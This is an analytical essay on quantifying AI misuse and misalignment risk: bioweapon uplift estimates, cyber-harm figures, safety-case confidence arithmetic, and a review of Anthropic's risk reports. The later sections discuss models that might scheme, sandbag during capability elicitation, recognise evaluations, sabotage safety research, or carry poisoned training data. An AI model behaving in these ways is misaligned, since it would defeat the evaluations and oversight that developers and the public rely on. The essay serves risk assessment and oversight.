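The fourth row is the hardest to estimate because there have been almost no attempts, so Righetti looked for comparable events. Known cases of people with scientific training who sought biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, while publicly listed attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1. He chose 0.03 for graduates, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Biosecurity experts and forecasters in a larger survey often gave much higher figures. Righetti thought some of them had misread the question, so he treated their answers as an upper limit.

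The bottom row sums to 0.0081 capable attempts a year without AI and 0.0568 with it. Righetti puts the chance that a release becomes an epidemic at 20%, so the annual probability of an epidemic is about 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the expected deaths are about 4,000 and 28,000 a year. The published probabilities are close to these, but the published death estimates are half as high.

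| | Rounded values multiplied | Righetti's simulated median (90% interval) | Reviewers' median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability without AI | 0.16% | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) |
| Annual probability with AI | 1.14% | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 4,000 | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) |
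| Expected deaths per year with AI | 28,000 | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

Dividing 14,000 deaths by a probability of 1.05% gives about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, roughly half of 2.5 million. The result is lower mainly because the 2.5 million is a mean, raised by a small chance of an enormous epidemic, while Righetti's headline figures are medians. He ran 100,000 simulations, each of which gave a value for expected deaths, and reported the middle value.

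A government that wants to know the average number of deaths a year needs the mean, which is well above the median when results are this lopsided. If the simulated results are lognormal, as the intervals suggest, their means are about four times their medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths without AI and 58,000 with it. The "expected deaths" of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, so they are better described as typical estimates than as expected values in the strict sense.

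In the table, the PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, although they are only a sixth of the people capable of an attack. With AI, the graduates account for about 60%. The trial that Righetti imagines would measure only the rise in the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. That change alone would raise the annual probability from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The remaining two-thirds of the increase depends on two of his assumptions that are plausible but that the trial would not test: that AI would also help the other groups, and that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try an attack because it would be easier.

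Even the measured part takes some interpretation. Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in at least a month's work would still be trying after three months, the length of his hypothetical trial. Applying the full 10 points to real attackers might therefore overstate their gain, unless the trial's volunteers gave up at a similar rate. But the few attackers who persisted for a year or more might gain more than the trial showed.

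Results from a real trial can be used in the same calculation. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, slightly fewer novices completed the core tasks with AI than without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so the trial is evidence against a 10-point rise from mid-2025 models. But it does not exclude a 7-point rise, which in Righetti's model would increase the annual probability to about 0.38%, more than double the baseline. The comparison is rough because Righetti's hypothetical graduates would have to complete the whole process, while the novices attempted separate tasks.

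Righetti asked six specialists and five highly rated forecasters to review the model and make their own estimates. Their median estimates started from about the same baseline as his but rose less with AI. The median specialist thought AI would raise the number of people able to carry out such an attack to 350,000, compared with Righetti's estimate of 981,000. The reviewers' agreement with him on other values is weaker evidence because they had read a draft with his numbers and reasoning before answering, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Individual reviewers also disagreed so much that some of their 90% intervals did not overlap.

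Righetti's interval for deaths with AI spans a factor of about 250, but the ratio of deaths with AI to deaths without it is less uncertain than either estimate. The chance of an epidemic and the deaths it would cause are the same with and without AI in this scenario, so errors in them cancel out in the ratio. Someone who thinks epidemics would kill a tenth as many people should still accept the sevenfold increase, unless they disagree about who gains ability or motivation.

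Righetti also values the additional 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that an AI model that crossed the threshold would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition, as he quotes it, describes an outcome without a probability, so a single epidemic of the size he models would meet it whether or not AI had made the epidemic more likely. His risk model adds an estimate of likelihood before any safeguards, but a developer still has to decide what likelihood it will accept.

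### A dollar figure for cyberattacks and none for biology

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) tries to convert companies' differently worded capability thresholds into a common measure. It estimates that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper divides this among ten types of attack and estimates how many more attacks AI would cause and how many of these would succeed. For password theft by phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. It assumes that 12% of these 16 million extra attempts succeed and cost $10,000 each, which adds $19.2 billion of harm a year.

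This counts only the additional attempts. If attackers who were already active used the same model and their success rate also rose from 10% to 12%, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion. The paper's general formula allows for such gains, but its published total leaves them out.

The calculation uses a capability test result for only two of the ten attack types, ransomware and data theft against large companies. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs, so the paper assumes that 60% of the additional attacks of these types succeed. If the model had failed every run, the total would still be $49.9 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, for which the inputs are the authors' judgements. Multiplying separate estimates for each phase of an attack on a large company gives a success rate of 8.4%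 instead of 60%. The paper reports this conflict but doesn't resolve it. With the lower rate, the total would fall to about $52 billion.

The model also assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI. If better defences prevented half of the added harm from common crimes, the total would be $43.1 billion. Access affects the total far more. The paper assumes that releasing the AI model's weights would double the harm, while limiting access to vetted customers would cut it to $0.32 billion. No published evidence supports these multipliers, so the $0.32 billion figure is best read as a target for safeguards. To bring the harm below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure that comes with public access.

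The paper's only strong claim from these numbers is that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even at the bottom of the range for total cybercrime, where the added harm is $13.6 billion. The claim would fail only if the inputs were wrong by more than a factor of ten, in the same direction. The $1 billion figure is a rough threshold borrowed from a California law about single incidents. Most of the estimated harm comes from millions of small crimes, so exceeding the threshold does not mean that any one attack would be catastrophic.

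The paper gives no number for the expected harm from biological attacks. Almost no sophisticated attacks have occurred, so nobody can observe how often they happen, how often they succeed, or how many people they kill. Better elicitation could make expert estimates more careful, but nobody could check them against a record of past attacks. The paper also found no test that covers the whole harm pathway, that outside researchers have validated, and that models have not already mastered. A usable threshold would need expert estimates of how much AI helps with the physical and practical steps, and nobody has published those in a form that all companies could use.

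Righetti faced the same lack of attacks and still published an estimate, partly because his aim was different. He wanted to tell decision-makers what a hypothetical trial result might imply, and a wide range is useful for that. The aim of *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* was a limit that outsiders could audit and a regulator might one day enforce. An interval from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths would be a poor basis for such a limit.

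The two fields also differ less than the paper suggests. Researchers can at least measure the total harm from cybercrime and correct a bad forecast later. But the paper's estimates of how much AI adds to that total, and how much safeguards would reduce it, are mostly as untested as those for biology. The paper uses neither the expert elicitation nor the Monte Carlo simulation that SaferAI's method calls for, so its $67.9 billion figure has no uncertainty interval of its own.

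For the automation of AI research, the paper does not estimate expected harm, because there is no defined attack to count. Instead, it proposes a limit on the speed of progress, which a company would cross if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for three months or more. By the paper's calculation, Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the trend. This limit is much easier to check than a harm estimate, but a company would cross it only after progress had accelerated.

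### Whether to publish such numbers

A developer that releases a model has judged the added harm acceptable, whether or not it wrote down an estimate. Publishing an estimate lets other people see where they disagree with it. For example, Righetti and his specialist reviewers differed most clearly over how many people AI would enable. A trial could help settle that question, which would have stayed hidden if both sides had only called the risk "significant".

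Another advantage of numbers, according to Murray and colleagues, is that they can turn out to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will multiply cyber damage by ten and damage stays flat, the modellers have to explain why. Regulators also need an estimate of harm to limit harm directly, as they do in aviation, or to compare AI with other dangers when dividing a budget among them.

Critics also have good reasons to doubt such estimates. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, both covered in Righetti's literature review, used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions. Years without an attack are weak evidence of whether the true rate is one in a hundred years or one in a thousand. Public records may be badly incomplete. Recorded cases suggest about 0.3 attempts a year to use the poison ricin in the United States, but some experts told Righetti that the real number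 was above ten. Terrorists also copy one another and respond to defences, so the rate of attacks can change abruptly.

Uncertainty grows at each stage between the test and the harm. The low and high estimates from Righetti's reviewers differed by a factor of about 10 for the number of people with the means to attack, 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and 1,000 for deaths. Reporting only one number hides this uncertainty. If a company promised to stop at an annual probability of 1%, Righetti's median would be just over the limit and his reviewers' median well under it, even though the two medians are close given how uncertain both are. A company that wanted to release its model could get the answer it preferred by adjusting one input that nobody can check.

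Secrecy makes checking harder still. Righetti withholds much of his reasoning about the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, because the details might help an attacker, and offers more of it to some decision-makers on request. That is the responsible choice, but most readers must take his estimate of one of the six quantities largely on trust.

On balance, these objections count more against using the numbers as pass marks than against publishing them. An estimate that spans a factor of 250 cannot show whether a model falls just above or just below a limit, but it can show which assumptions affect the result most if readers can see the inputs as well as the total. Righetti's model is available as an online calculator in which anyone can change the values. For example, a reader who accepts every assumption except that AI would lead more people to attempt an attack can reset that row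 of the table to its baseline, which lowers the annual probability from about 1.1% to 0.7%.

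## Estimating the risk that no test covered

An expected-harm estimate requires a number for every step and route, including those that nobody tested. The right way to estimate a missing number depends on the kind of gap in the evidence. An assessor can bound the effect of an untested step but not the effect of an untested route. Small samples, missing scenarios, combined claims and old results each require a different calculation. The attack probabilities in the worked examples below are illustrative.

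### Untested steps and untested routes

When an attack requires every step in a chain, the assessor can set an upper bound on its chance of success by assuming that attackers always complete the untested steps. Suppose a chain has four steps, and tests give chances of 0.3 and 0.5 for completing two of them. Setting the other two to 1 gives a bound of 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.15. The true chance can't be higher, however much AI helps with the untested steps, but it can be much lower. If the chances of completing the untested steps are 0.2 and 0.5, the true chance is 0.015, a tenth of the bound.

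The bound holds only if the 0.5 is conditional on completing the first tested step. If evaluators measured the two steps on separate groups of people, the chance of completing both could be as high as 0.3. If weak elicitation made the 0.3 too low, the 0.15 is also too low.

The assessor can also calculate the most that AI could add at an untested step. If attackers complete the step 20% of the time without AI, even perfect help would multiply the chance of the whole attack succeeding by no more than five. Murray and colleagues sought no new estimates for steps that attackers complete more than 85% of the time without AI. At 85%, perfect help with one step would raise the risk by at most 18%, but perfect help with three such steps could raise it by 63%.

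In biology this kind of bound gives little reassurance, because models do well on tests of the informational steps and the bound stays high. A low estimate has to come from the physical steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that none of its indicators specifically tests the last stage of an attack. It also cites evidence that AI and laboratory automation are weakening the physical barriers, and recommends treating those barriers as temporary protection and monitoring them. An assessor can still replace the 1 with a lower figure based on evidence from outside AI testing, but should report the result with both figures.

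An untested route needs its own estimated probability of success, because setting it to 1 makes the total 1 as well. Suppose a tested route works 15% of the time and an untested one 10%. If the two are independent, at least one works 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 = 23.5% of the time. If the untested route actually works 60% of the time, the total is 66%. Results from the first route don't limit the second, so the 10% needs its own argument, such as a record of how often the route worked before AI and a reason to think that AI has changed that rate little. An assessor who doubts that the routes are independent can use the sum of the two figures, here 25%, as an upper bound on the chance that at least one works.

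*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that when attackers can complete a stage in several ways, using the success rate of only one makes the overall risk estimate too low.

Risk analysts have a standard way to allow for routes that nobody listed. They add a "leak" term, ℓ, for the chance that the attack succeeds by some route missing from the model:

P = 1 − (1 − ℓ)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A leak of 5% would raise the 23.5% to 27.3%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. This gives the same result as assuming that they had included every route, though they don't claim to have done so. Even a rough figure with a stated reason would be better.

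### When every attempt fails

The formula for a trial in which nobody succeeds also applies to a model that fails all *n* independent attempts at a task. For 30 attempts, the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a quick approximation, here 10%.

When a model fails every run of a test, the result can look like stronger evidence than it is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 runs of a simulated attack on a company network and Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 10. The paper puts both models' chance of success below 5%. But at 95% confidence, 15 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 18%, and 10 failures with up to 26%. It would take 59 failures in a row to support "below 5%". The paper does report the uncertainty for GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten runs, giving an interval of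 3% to 56%.

The paper proposes that a company should strengthen its safeguards once the lower end of such an interval is above zero. Under the paper's method, a single success always puts it above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would avoid triggering the rule in about 60% of ten-run tests, but in only about 5% of 59-run tests. A developer who runs fewer tests is therefore less likely to have to act, which is a good reason to require companies, as the paper does, to fix the number of runs in advance.

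The bound applies only to tasks like the ones tested. Thirty attempts might be ten at each of three tasks. If a model always passes or always fails a given task, the thirty attempts count as only three, and the upper bound rises to 63%. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a score on a standard set of questions predicts performance on similar questions, but real tasks don't come from a standard set.

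It also applies only to the budget the evaluators allowed. On the simulated company network, models' performance improved by up to 59% when evaluators let them process 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) instead of 10 million, and showed no sign of levelling off.

### Scenarios that nobody modelled

Suppose the modelled scenarios add up to $300 million of expected harm a year. If they account for 90% of the true risk, the total is $300 million ÷ 0.9 = $333 million. If they account for only 30%, it is $1 billion. Whoever makes the estimate therefore has to justify the share they use. Nuclear engineers, who have long used probabilistic risk assessment, call uncertainty about how much risk a model leaves out "completeness uncertainty".

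An assessor can estimate the share by taking the list of scenarios as it stood a year ago and calculating how much of the harm since then came from scenarios on the list. This works better for cybercrime than for biology, where there are almost no attacks to count. Even for cybercrime, the estimate may be too optimistic, because AI could make new kinds of attack practical, and the list would then cover a smaller share of future harm than of past harm.

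Another way to estimate how many scenarios were missed is to have two teams list scenarios independently. If one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different scenarios, so about five are missing. But teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing scenarios too low. The method also counts scenarios without weighing the harm in each.

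Murray and colleagues judged that new scenarios were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but gave no figure. They were responding to experts who had suggested that AI might lead to wholly new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with software that spreads by itself. About seven months later, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which fitted none of the study's nine cyber scenarios. The list was therefore incomplete even for the near future, but one incident isn't enough to estimate what share of the harm was missing.

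Dividing by a share also gives a poor estimate if the missing scenarios are rare and extreme. A scenario with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage would add $1 billion to expected annual harm, more than three times the modelled total in the example. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme risks separately, because their method probably underestimates them.

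Some developers may prefer to limit the harm from unknown attacks instead of estimating it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one such proposal, a safety case based on the claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nobody can test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so this safety case relies on monitoring after release. The developer must detect any new kind of attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and take the model offline within another day if the argument no longer holds.

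This limits how long an unexpected danger can last only if the monitoring works. If it might fail, someone has to estimate the harm from an attack that nobody can yet describe, which monitoring was meant to make unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on society's resilience. Developers of open-weight models have the further difficulty that they can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

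### Combining confidence across claims

The conclusion that a model is safe usually depends on several claims, each of which may be wrong. If five independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a general method for building safety cases, multiplies confidence in this way when the claims together logically imply the conclusion. It also gives a more cautious rule that adds up the doubts about each claim. Five doubts of 5% add up to 25%, so confidence in the conclusion is at least 75%.

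Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the monitoring part of their safety case, which has seven components that need a probability. To be 95% confident in that part alone, a developer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component. They think this would be extremely hard, partly because the claims concern how people and organisations will behave.

Full safety cases are much larger. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) examined six published examples from various fields and found an average of 110 pieces of evidence in each. If a conclusion required all 110 to be sound, and each independently had a 99% chance of being sound, the overall confidence would be 33%. Barrett and colleagues also point out that when confidences are multiplied, every additional claim with any doubt attached lowers the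 result, even if the developer added it to make the argument more careful.

The 77% is correct only if the five claims are independent. If all five depend on the same fact and are true or false together, the chance that all are true is 95%. If no two can be false together, it is 75%. A developer who ignores dependence between claims that all have to be true can therefore be underconfident, provided each 95% is correct.

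That condition fails when the assessor has left the same doubt out of every claim. Suppose evaluators are 95% sure of each of five results, assuming the model tried its best. Barrett and colleagues had an AI model simulate a panel of experts, which put a 19% probability on the objection that a model might scheme and evade the fine-tuning meant to reveal its abilities. If that happened here, all five results would be worthless, so the combined confidence would be 0.81 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 63%. The 19% is a weak estimate, but Murray and colleagues expect that if they added the probability of under-elicitation to their risk models, it would matter more than any other parameter because it would affect every scenario at once.

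Dependence matters more when a developer offers one argument as a back-up for another, because a back-up helps only to the extent that it doesn't fail for the same reasons. Suppose a company argues that its model can't help with an attack, and that its safeguards would prevent misuse even if it could. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. But an attacker who stole the model might retrain it, which could bring out hidden abilities and remove the safeguards. If every failure had a shared cause like this, both arguments would be wrong 10% of the time, and the second would add nothing.

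The list of claims may also be incomplete. One of the methods that Diemert and Weber compare accounts for this with a "leakage" setting, the chance that the conclusion is false even if every supporting claim is true. A leakage of 10% would lower the 77% to 70%. They estimate that applying such a method to a typical safety case takes 13 to 26 hours, assuming five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence. Five minutes may be enough to check that someone approved a document but not to assess an uplift trial.

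Before combining any numbers, the assessor has to check that each one applies to the right claim. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) grades evidence in words, on a five-level scale. Google DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably match the best humans at acting undetected on the company's own tasks. They gave only weak support to the claim that it lacks this ability in real use. A release decision depends on the second claim, so using the confidence from the first would make the model look safer than the evidence shows.

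### How quickly a rule-out claim ages

A rule-out claim about one fixed model becomes less reliable as people find better tools and prompts for it. A claim that also has to cover the developer's next models ages faster, at the speed of AI progress. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a capability becomes dangerous at *m* times the tested level, the margin lasts

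3.6 × log₂(*m*) months.

The next table compares this with a doubling time of six months and with one half as long as METR's.

| Margin when tested | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 12 months | 6 months |

At METR's rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 3.2 in six months, the longest planned gap between Anthropic's risk reports. If a model's time horizon is a third of the limit when one report is published, a successor could therefore exceed the limit before the next.

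The margin is uncertain too. With the factor-of-2.3 error that ErnestScribbler considered, a fourfold margin could last from about 3 to 11 months. He also found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the danger level is a fixed number of hours, that increase alone shortens the margin by between one and two months.

Margins are especially hard to measure with tests that models have nearly mastered. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts a January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra already thought this was much too low. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the danger level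 were 48 hours, the model could have had a ninefold margin or none. METR's figure for public models in November, up to 27 hours, is close to Cotra's original forecast, although it comes from a new set of tasks.

The doubling time can also change. Cotra notes that time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. If that contribution keeps growing, a calculation with a fixed doubling time will make margins look longer than they are.

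There is also evidence that tests exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those that AI could complete at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. This gap is a serious objection to using such estimates to forecast the automation of research. It is less reassuring about misuse, because attackers can choose the tasks that suit a model best.

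A smooth trend can also hide a sudden change in what a model can complete. On the simulated company network, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in February 2026 and never finished in ten attempts. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished six times in ten. GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 but finished only twice. A developer that measured its margin in average steps would have seen a moderate improvement between February and April, even though models had begun to complete the full attack. Barnett and Thiergart had warned that the early signs of a dangerous ability might appear at the same time as the ability itself.

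### Margins, precaution and sensitivity analysis

Developers can respond to these gaps by acting before a model reaches the danger level, treating a model as dangerous without proof that it is, or checking whether the unknown numbers would change the decision.

A safety margin has to cover both growth until the next test and error in the current one. At METR's rate of growth, a developer that tests every six months and whose results might be wrong by a factor of 2.3 needs a margin of about 7.3 times (3.2 for growth × 2.3 for error). Testing every three months reduces this to about 4 times. A wide margin makes the developer restrict or delay models that were safe, so more frequent testing may be worth the extra work. A margin is also measured from a test score, so it can't be applied to an untested route.

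Precautionary classification doesn't require a score. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk, but treated the model as if it did. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. This is sensible when tests can't rule out a danger, but the resulting filters may also block legitimate researchers' work. A company also has less reason to pay for a better test once the result can no longer change the classification.

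A precautionary classification doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough, and it only postpones the problem of ruling out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic kept its later models in the same precautionary category, but then had to argue that they were below the next threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. By Opus 4.6, the company described that argument as less clear. For an open-weight model, precaution may mean not releasing the weights.

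Sensitivity analysis requires the fewest resources, since it takes only an analyst's time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* took its success rates for the steps of a network attack from a different kind of attack, so it varied the two rates judged least reliable. The estimated chance of completing the whole attack ranged from about 5% to 12%, with a central estimate of 8.4%. The paper also excluded all the added harm from common crimes such as phishing, and the remaining added harm was about $18 billion a year, still far above its $1 billion reference point. That makes the paper's main conclusion more credible, but the analyst chooses which numbers to vary and how far. Varying them one at a time also misses any shared cause, such as weak elicitation, that would change many of them together.

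The method is most useful when the assessor works backwards from the decision. In the example with two routes, suppose the developer will accept a 20% total chance of success. If the tested route is at 15%, the untested one must be below about 6%. Specialists may not know whether the true figure is 2% or 4% but still agree that it is under 6%. If they can't agree on that, the developer should test the route before release or, if no safe test exists, guard the model as though the route works.

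## What developers' reports claim, and what outside reviewers found

Outsiders have to rely on what a developer publishes to work out how much risk its tests left uncovered. The most useful parts of a report for this are the threat model, the tests tied to it, the gaps the developer admits, and the level of risk it states. Anthropic's reports contain all four, and METR has reviewed several of the reports, so they are the best place to compare a developer's claims with its evidence.

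### Ratings in place of yes or no

Anthropic's system cards used to focus on whether a model was above or below a capability threshold. Version 3 of its policy puts more emphasis on an overall risk rating. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the model as the first Anthropic evaluated under the new policy. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must now discuss how the model affects the latest risk report.

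The February 2026 risk report was the first under this policy. It rates four threat models.

| Threat model | Possible harm | Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, such as the results of safety research | No dangerous, coherent goals | Very low but not negligible |
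| Automated research | AI speeds up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power, or to let AI systems with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe | Far from fully automating the work | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources obtain a weapon | High levels of knowledge, so it needs the stronger safeguards | Very low but not negligible |
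| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams create something far worse than past catastrophes | Not yet able to help such teams | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic gives these ratings without probabilities, which makes them hard to use in an estimate of expected harm. The forms of sabotage it prioritises could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. "Very low but not negligible" could describe either a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of such sabotage, though the first would add a thousand times as much expected harm as the second.

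Labels this broad can also hide changes in risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows that Anthropic had used the same phrase for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Opus 4.6 was more capable but got the same rating, so either the risk had barely changed or the category was broad enough to cover both levels of risk.

An overall rating has an advantage over a yes-or-no answer because it can take account of safeguards. The rating for known weapons depends heavily on safeguards, since the models contain a lot of information about biology. Anthropic says this rating describes both its marginal risk and the absolute risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because developers of open-weight models release models that anyone can alter and so can't match those practices.

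### Scores borrowed from other models

For known weapons, the February report lists six results under Opus 4.6. Three of them came from other models.

| Test | Result listed for Opus 4.6 | Model that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-day planning trial | Uplift of 2.53 times | Opus 4 |
| Three days of conversations with biosecurity specialists | Substantially more risk in parts of the pathway, but critical errors remained | Opus 4 |
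| First long virology task | 0.89 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 | Opus 4.6 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 48.3%, against 22.1% for experts | Opus 4.6 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Above the human baseline on all four | Opus 4.6 |

Anthropic labels the borrowed results and explains that the table gives the best score from any other model when that score is higher than the featured model's, or when the featured model did not take the test. Borrowing a higher score, as with Sonnet 4.5, is cautious. The Opus 4 trial, however, probably understates what Opus 4.6 could do for a novice, because Opus 4 is an older and generally weaker model.

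The company runs these trials only on models below the frontier, to decide whether lighter safeguards are enough. Claude Sonnet 4 had an uplift of 1.70 times in its own trial and kept the lighter safeguards. Models at least as capable as Opus 4 get stronger safeguards automatically. This is a sensible use of a testing budget if the only question is which safeguards to apply. But an assessor who wants to know how bad a failure of those safeguards would be needs the uplift from the strongest model, which the report does not include.

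All six results concern biology, although the category also includes chemical weapons. Anthropic concentrates on biological threats with pandemic potential because it thinks a chemical catastrophe on that scale would require many separate attacks, which would give the authorities chances to intervene. That is a plausible reason to test biology first. But in a coverage table based on these results, the chemical rows would still be untested, and any claim that their risk is low would depend on this argument alone.

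Anthropic acknowledges the main gap, which is that its proxy tasks differ from a real project lasting months. Its explanation of why the safeguards are adequate also makes a less obvious assumption, that a non-expert would need persistent guidance for weeks or months. Anthropic says it would have less confidence in the safeguards if short interactions were enough to help. None of the six results measures how long the help would have to last. This assumption became important when Anthropic discovered that some of its safeguards had not been running.

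### A corrected estimate

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web, the company now rates the biological and chemical risk that its models posed in February as "low", up from "very low" in the February report. It raised the rating because it had discovered the eleven-month gap in its filtering of contractor traffic, not because of a new capability test. That traffic ran through platforms that Anthropic had not considered in the February report.

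Around 50,000 people had unfiltered access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often without screening that could stop even the low-skilled actors in the threat model. The February report had described other exceptions to the filters in some detail, including up to 10,000 exemptions for a life sciences company and a separate product for American government users with security clearances, so a reader could easily have assumed the list was complete.

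After the discovery, Anthropic searched the affected conversations using Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, plus a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the rest. If none of 30 randomly chosen transcripts is concerning, as many as 34 of the 378 could be, at 95% confidence. The real number is probably much smaller, since most people in those exercises were presumably doing their jobs. The search's reliability also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which reviewers can't learn by reading only the flagged ones.

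Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. This reasoning assumes that a novice needs sustained help to gain substantial uplift. If a few short conversations were enough, their length would be much less reassuring. The company also concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems of the same kind that it did not know about, which is a reason to raise the estimate of uncovered risk even if this gap did no harm.

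### Why the misalignment rating rose

The August report also raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment here roughly means reasoning that affects a model's output and that a well-informed person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

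The two ratings apply to somewhat different threat models. In February, Anthropic called the category sabotage and included harm that a model might cause inadvertently, even through innocent mistakes. The August version excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A narrower definition should lower the rating if nothing else changes, so the rise is more significant than it looks. The change in definition also means that some of the risk counted in February no longer appears under this heading.

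Anthropic builds the August argument from eight claims. It divides the risk into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model across most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

and the total is the sum of the three. Mowshowitz accepts this arithmetic but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure the terms.

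Many of the claims depend on the first, which is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning through a complex plan without writing any of it down. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. An example with invented numbers shows how much that could matter. Suppose that, if the models lack covert capabilities, there is a 1% chance of unknown, widespread misalignment, and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the harm. If the models have such capabilities, the figures are 5% and 80%, because both the tests and the safeguards would work less well. An assessor who gives covert capabilities a 10% probability would multiply the expected harm by

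0.9 × 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0067.

About 60% of that total comes from the case the assessor thinks is unlikely. The support for the first claim comes largely from evaluations, and one limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Mowshowitz also found an inconsistency in the ratings. The eighth claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone poisoning a model's training data, is "low". Total risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its parts, so it can't be "very low". Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low" for the total and that it had chosen "low" because of uncertainty. Perhaps the company uses the words loosely, but numerical estimates would have exposed the problem before publication.

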